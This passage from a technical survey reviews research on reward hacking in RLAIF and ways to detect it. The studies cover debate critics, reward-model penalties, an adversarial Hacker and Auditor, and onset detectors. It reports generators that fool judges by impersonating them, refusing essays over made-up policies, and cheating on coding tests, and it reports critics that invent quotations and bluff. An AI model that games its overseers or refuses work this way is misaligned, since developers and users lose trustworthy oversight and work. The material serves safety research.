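Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $C_{\text{accepted}}$ and $C_{\text{rejected}}$ are the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. At 20% prevalence, the small coding model from *Honesty Is a Race* would score 0.26. The judge's coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic but stayed stable for much longer in the runs with one.

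Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also trained the generator more slowly, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable and used only half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the stability came from slower training.

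Still, the solutions suggest that the critic did change what the generator learned. Without a critic, the generator learned to add comments impersonating the judge or an opponent and approving its own work. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch if letter 8 has already been typed. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. The generator followed its solution with remarks by an imaginary opponent who could find no flaws, and the judge accepted the solution. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000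 words to 500.

Generators trained with a critic did not develop this habit, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The generators and critics also didn't just keep adapting to each other without improving overall. When the researchers paired generators and critics from slightly different stages of training, both improved early on and then roughly levelled off.

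### What the critics learned to do

At first, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of the critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to accept the claims in long texts. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these early runs. The simple model predicts this collapse when the critic wins whether or not the answer is right.

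The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every excess word. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text, and could occasionally dominate the debate. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

A word limit can also exclude good critiques. A critic can describe a failing test or a wrong calculation in 100 words, but may need more to explain why a subtle assumption fails. The limit therefore favors flaws that a checker can verify from a brief excerpt.

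A good objection can be short. In one example, the generator had to find the smallest value of an expression with three variables. It calculated a lower bound for their sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that at the bound, the equation whose roots were the three variables had only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer.

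Other critiques were bluffs that claimed flaws in correct solutions. Most runs used a prompt that called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end. It learned to behave the same way whether its prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest case against every solution, because a critic gets almost no reward for confirming a correct solution.

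The critic pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes but occasionally earned a fraction of the reward. Because the reward averages the votes, a quibble that changes one vote in eight earns 0.125. If the majority verdict set the whole reward, that quibble would earn nothing, but the signal would be noisier.

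Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the critic, so the critic's job is to put pressure on the generator, like a lawyer arguing one side as strongly as possible. They are less comfortable with the crude tactics in the transcripts, where the critic wrote in capitals and insisted that a solution had a catastrophic flaw and the judge had to reject it. A critic trained this way would also be a poor reviewer for programmers, who need to know when their code is fine.

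### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues also ran the experiment with a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. It could hardly solve problems itself, so it had to rely on the debate. The critic now won mostly by bluffing. It invented quotations from the generator's solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid points were nearly always about copying mistakes.

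With the weakened judge, the verdicts and the generator's accuracy held up best when the generator could rebut the critique, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. A plausible reason is that the generator can easily expose invented quotations attributed to it, which lowers $b$. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal. The generator also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

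In another test, the generator was prompted to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training it did so, sometimes clumsily, but it later solved the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This also happened without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win.

They then told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge often accepted them, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. In the simple model, this can happen as long as the judge still accepts real flaws more often than invented ones. Kenton and colleagues say that a misleading prompt is a fairly mild test. A model that had learned deception during earlier training might not stop deceiving so easily. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an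 accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

### When the critic knows the truth

Debate assumes that a critic that finds a real flaw can convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues examined this by training only the critic, using true answers, on solutions from a fixed generator. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly in this version.

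The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a critic can recognize a wrong answer and still have trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changes its initial judgment. This is a problem for the founding assumption of debate, because if a critic can increase its reward faster by exploiting the judge's habits than by explaining real errors, training will favor exploiting those habits.

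The experiment's rules also made it harder than necessary to persuade the judge honestly. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Even after confirming the critic's objection, the judge might have to work out the answer independently. If the debate were about whether a proof is valid, the judge would only need to confirm one serious error.

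### Easier problems

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent project that also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques. A generator can improve even while the judge rejects more and more correct work, as long as right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones.

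Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The model in the other project, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems before training, and judging the answers was also easy. They think the researchers on that project limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave some room for improvement.

When problems are easy, a critic has few real flaws to report. If it finds 60% of flaws and about 25% of answers are wrong, as at the peak of Google DeepMind's runs with a critic, it has a real flaw to report in about 15% of debates. If 5% of answers are wrong, that falls to 3%. In the remaining debates, it can earn reward only by bluffing about flaws it hasn't found, so training rewards better bluffing more often than better searching.

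The limits on the critic probably also matter. Google DeepMind's critics dominated the debate when they had no word limit, and fabricated evidence when the judge was too weak to check it. Hard problems alone are therefore not enough to stop a critic from exploiting the judge.

### When an untrained critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's side of the problem without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker one judged it. In the debate condition, a critic also stated whether it agreed with the answer and why. The tasks were programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles.

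The table gives the gain in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns cover a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and show how often it worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing what it had read.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
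|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. The first gain also depends on the prompt, shrinking to 7.3 points with a simpler one. Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, the mistake that does more harm in training.

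Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and if the judge treats the critic's claims as something to verify. Neither condition held in the last two rows, where the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, much like the human raters who relied too heavily on AI assistance. Because the two conditions failed together, and with only five pairings, the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough.

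The Google DeepMind results fit the same conditions. The normal judge reasoned through the solution and the critique step by step and could reject fabricated criticisms. The critic's fabrications succeeded with the weakened judge, which could not check anything.

Elasky and colleagues' critics were not rewarded for winning and were free to agree with the generator. They erred mostly by approving wrong answers, whereas debate training pushes critics towards objecting to everything. So if an untrained critic helps the judge in a test, a developer can't assume that it will still help after thousands of rewarded debates.

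### Whether the critic has to learn

If an untrained critic already helps, training it may be unnecessary. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with best-of-N selection, which approximates training with less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. They could then favor the solutions that the judge scored highest, as training a generator would, and the critiques that lowered a solution's score the most, as training a critic would. Some runs added 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brought the total to over 52,000 model calls per question.

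On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy because it favored wrong programs that looked good. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs.

For example, suppose the judge scores a wrong program at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.7. An ordinary critique lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.6, while the most damaging critique lowers them to 0.2 and 0.5. The correct program already ranks first after the ordinary critique, so the harsher one can't improve the choice.

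The test used only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment say it could have missed a small benefit. The critics also could not reason privately. They often listed several supposed flaws, withdrew them, and only then found a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.

In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two sides have to train together. The results probably differ because best-of-N selection only chooses, separately for each question, among solutions the generator already writes, whereas training can teach the generator a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A frozen critic can't learn to expose that trick.

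Another Google DeepMind experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while each problem may require different mathematics. A generator that has found such a weakness can exploit it on any problem, so a critic that learns to point it out may help more in training than it appears to in a test on separate questions.

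The effect of rebuttals also varied across the experiments. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, while Arcadia Alignment found that they helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs. In the Google DeepMind runs, they helped only the weakened judge. A rebuttal is most useful when the critic makes a false objection that the judge can't dismiss alone. Elasky and colleagues' critics seldom made false objections, and Google DeepMind's normal judge could usually dismiss them without a rebuttal.

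## Updating reward models as generators learn to exploit them

Like a frozen critic, a fixed reward model can miss a growing share of flaws as the generator trains against it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 outputs have a flaw, and that the reward model marks down 16 of them and overlooks 4, for a recall of 80%. Training removes most of the flaws that the reward model penalizes, leaving perhaps 2, but does nothing to discourage the kind it overlooks. If that kind also raises the score slightly, it spreads, say to 10 outputs. Now only 12 of every 100 outputs are flawed, but the reward model catches just 2 of those 12, or 17%. Its recall on a test set of old outputs would still be 80%.

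From this point on, the overlooked flaw accounts for much of the difference between high and low scores, so further training mostly spreads it.

### When scores part from a better judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). One model served as the gold standard and labeled the data for training smaller reward models. When they trained a generator against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score roughly followed

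$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the generator from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. On this curve, the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Penalizing the generator for drifting did not measurably improve the gold score.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with judges that reason before they score. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its ratings. Some judges gave a rating immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train generators for up to 1,200 steps.

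Most generators eventually got close to 9 out of 9 from the judge that trained them. What the gold judge thought of them varied:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold judge's ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Fell |
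| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Judges that did not reason led to a wide gap between the two ratings at every size, though larger judges delayed it. The last two judges led to almost no gap. A judge's agreement on existing answers did not predict the gap, since the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking.

However, the generators trained with the last two judges had not become good writers. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits, one of them refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing essays. It then added an end-of-answer marker and a note praising the refusal. The gold judge accepted the policy as real and gave the answer a score of 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this generator's outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to target the trick didn't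 help.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers with a baseline model's in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. This 8B generator scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training a good judge. The results could also mean that a judge that imitates this reasoning picks up its weaknesses, so outputs that fool the trained judge also fool the gold judge. Judges trained without the reasoning had different weaknesses, and the resulting gap between their verdicts and the gold judge's at least gave a warning.

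### Adding penalties during training

Instead of replacing the reward model, a developer can correct it while training continues. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a growing list of penalties:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether each is above or below the average for its prompt.
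2. It names a flaw that higher-scored outputs share. The system keeps the proposal only if the flaw appears for at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty.
4. A smaller model checks every new output against the whole list.
5. The system drops a penalty once no sampled output triggers it.

The reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

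$$r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the output triggers penalty $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the task is counseling, and the reward model gives 1.2 to a reply that asks three questions at once and 0.9 to a reply that asks one. A penalty for stacked questions lowers the first to 0.7, so training now favors the second. If the reward model had favored stacking by more than 0.5, one penalty would not have been enough.

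Several rules are meant to protect real quality. The instructions tell the proposing model to report only clear flaws and to leave out flaws found in lower-scored outputs, because the reward model already penalizes those. Each description must be narrow enough that a normal, good reply doesn't match it. If the model finds no suitable flaws, it should return an empty list. When it is unclear whether a proposal duplicates an existing penalty, the second check should discard it, since overlapping penalties would count the same flaw twice.

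These rules did not fully prevent overlap. Five of the 20 counseling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a technique works or a symptom matters. If all five were active, a single explanation could lower the score by 2.5 points, when the average reward-model score late in training was about 1. Some of these explanations might also be good practice. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgments, but no psychologist approved the penalties.

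Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counseling and story writing. They scored the results on separate benchmarks, from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for stories:

| | Counseling, best | Counseling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model, by contrast, gave higher scores to the generators trained without penalties. About 60% of those generators' counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story they wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

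The results come from one run per condition, and language models scored both benchmarks. In the main comparison, the judging model had also proposed the penalties. Two other AI judges rated the same counseling conversations and found gaps at least as large, but ratings from psychologists would be a useful check.

New penalties can target flaws nobody expected, unlike Agarwal and colleagues' reward tables, which were fixed in advance. A flaw still has to spread before the method can detect it, and it no longer lowers the reward once its penalty is dropped. In story writing, the system had to reintroduce a penalty for excessive length.

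The researchers also tried to fix the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new comparisons in which a high-scoring reply without penalties beat one that had triggered a penalty, and added these to the original set of roughly 30,000. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new generator with this reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different flaws.

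### Capping what a critic can deduct

The penalties in that system add up without limit. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) caps the total instead. Three AI evaluators rate an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A critic then looks for flaws and deducts 0.05 for each minor one, 0.10 for each moderate one and 0.15 for each severe one, up to a total of 0.15. It subtracts the same total from all three ratings.

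| Flaws reported | Sum of penalties | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| One minor | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ten minor | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| One severe | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Four severe | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The cap protects answers from a critic that invents flaws or reports the same one repeatedly. It also keeps the critic from overruling the three evaluators, except in close cases. But it also means that one factual error lowers an answer's score as much as four do.

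Yao and colleagues use the ratings to select training examples, not as a reward. If the ratings don't differ too much, an answer counts as a good example when all three adjusted ratings are at least 7, and as a bad one when all three are at most 4. The severity weights make no difference if the original ratings are always whole numbers, as they are in the published examples. An answer whose lowest rating is 7 no longer counts as good after a single minor flaw, while one rated 8 three times still does with four factual errors, because its adjusted ratings are 7.85.

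Adding the critic reduced the number of selected examples from 2,043 to 1,871. A model trained on the smaller set scored 7.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations rated by GPT-4o, compared with 7.24 without the critic and 7.41 before training. The other three caps, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, led to scores of 7.37, 7.46 and 7.48. If all ratings were whole numbers, the four caps would select the same examples, so either some ratings were fractions or the scores differ for another reason, such as chance.

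The cap would be riskier in a training reward, because a generator whose answer already contains one severe flaw would lose nothing more by adding others.

### Training an auditor against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploitable flaws in the reward model before they train the generator. They train one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model, and a small classifier, the Auditor, to detect the Hacker's exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an output is genuine. The Hacker's reward includes a term proportional to $\log A$, so its reward is lower for outputs that the Auditor rates as less likely to be genuine.

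Some of the Hacker's high-scoring outputs may really be good, and the Auditor shouldn't learn to reject those. The researchers therefore compare each one with two existing answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. They use it as an example of a trick only if this score is high:

$$(1-C)\,G$$

Here $G$ is how far the output outscores the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ is 1 if, in the reward model's activations, the output differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's output 4, then $G$ is 2. The result is 0.2 when $C$ is 0.9, and 1.8 when $C$ is 0.1. The rule keeps answers that are better in the usual way from counting as tricks, but an answer that is better for an unusual reason could still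 count as one.

The researchers also store old tricks that still fool the Auditor and discard those it easily recognizes, so that it keeps training on the hard cases and doesn't forget them.

The Auditor then stays fixed while they train the actual generator with the reward

$$r_{\text{RM}}\,A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strict the correction is. At $\gamma$ = 1, a trick with a score of 4 and an $A$ of 0.1 earns 0.4, while an honest answer with a score of 2 and an $A$ of 0.9 earns 1.8. This requires positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small $A$ would raise it.

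The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the third column, the researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs and did not use the Auditor.

| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
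| Held-out coding tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Retraining the reward model helped, but less than the Auditor did, which fits Baldo and colleagues' finding that one round of retraining isn't enough.

A fixed Auditor can go out of date, as a fixed reward model can. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor withstands ordinary training because the Hacker had been trained much harder to evade it. Still, the generator cheated on 18% of coding tasks after training, far more than before. The method also relies on task-specific measures of true quality to confirm the Auditor's examples of genuine answers, and many open-ended tasks have no such measure.

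### Finding the step where exploitation starts

A developer who knows when reward hacking began can return to an earlier version of the generator. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI detectors can find this point. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI judge scores outputs against a list of written criteria. The researchers planted a bias by adding 0.5 to the score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format.

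The researchers trained a 4B model on instruction following and health questions, with one bias per run. Reward hacking appeared in six of eight runs. They defined its onset as the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset.

The generator began exploiting a bias sooner if the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that accompany them. Blessing phrases were about equally common in good and bad answers to health questions, and the generator began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers on both tasks, and the generator didn't begin exploiting it until step 460 or later.

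The detectors saw the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The table compares an agent built for this purpose, a general coding agent (Claude Code with an Opus model) and a simple monitor that judged each step separately.

| Bias and task | Onset (range) | Purpose-built agent | Coding agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
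| Words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| Words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The purpose-built agent usually placed the onset of exploitation within 16 steps of the true onset. For the format bias, its estimate was 82 steps late, but exploitation grew slowly there and the estimate is within the range. The coding agent's estimate for the same bias was 180 steps too early.

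These figures don't show how soon a detector would flag reward hacking during training. The purpose-built agent compares early outputs with late ones and then narrows down the onset, so it uses outputs from after the step it identifies. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the table doesn't measure false alarms. Real judges have many biases at once, which would probably make detection harder.

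### Warning signs when true quality is unknown

Scores rise both when outputs improve and when verdicts get worse, as the unaided judge's did in the debate experiment, so a rising score is not a warning sign. It is more informative when nearly every output gets the top score, because the reward model then no longer separates good outputs from bad ones. Training methods that divide by the spread of the scores, as in the advantage formula at the start, can then turn tiny differences into large updates. But scores also bunch at the top when a task has become easy.

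A gap between the reward model's scores and a second judge's is a better signal of exploitation. But an exploit that fools both may not produce a gap, as with the invented policies, and a gap can also appear because the second judge undervalues a real improvement. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is less useful for detecting exploitation because the set doesn't include the generator's newest exploits.

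Developers can also look for wording or structure that spreads across unrelated prompts, as in the "galactic" stories. This doesn't require knowing which outputs are good. But some shared habits are harmless, and a generator that argues badly in a different way each time would leave no such pattern.

Outside benchmarks help most if they don't depend on an AI judge. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on a test with automatically checkable instructions, while a model trained without the bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the biased model scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5.

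The most direct check is for experts to read a random sample of recent high-scoring outputs. If 5% of these outputs contain a new exploit, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one, though the experts still have to recognize it.

Developers can also test an overseer by rewarding a separate model for exposing its weaknesses, as Beigi and colleagues do with the Hacker. This can reveal a weakness before the generator finds it, though a failed search may only mean that the attacking model was too weak. The attacking model may also learn behavior it was never rewarded for. The Hacker trained only on coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, so developers have reason to keep such models separate from the ones they release.
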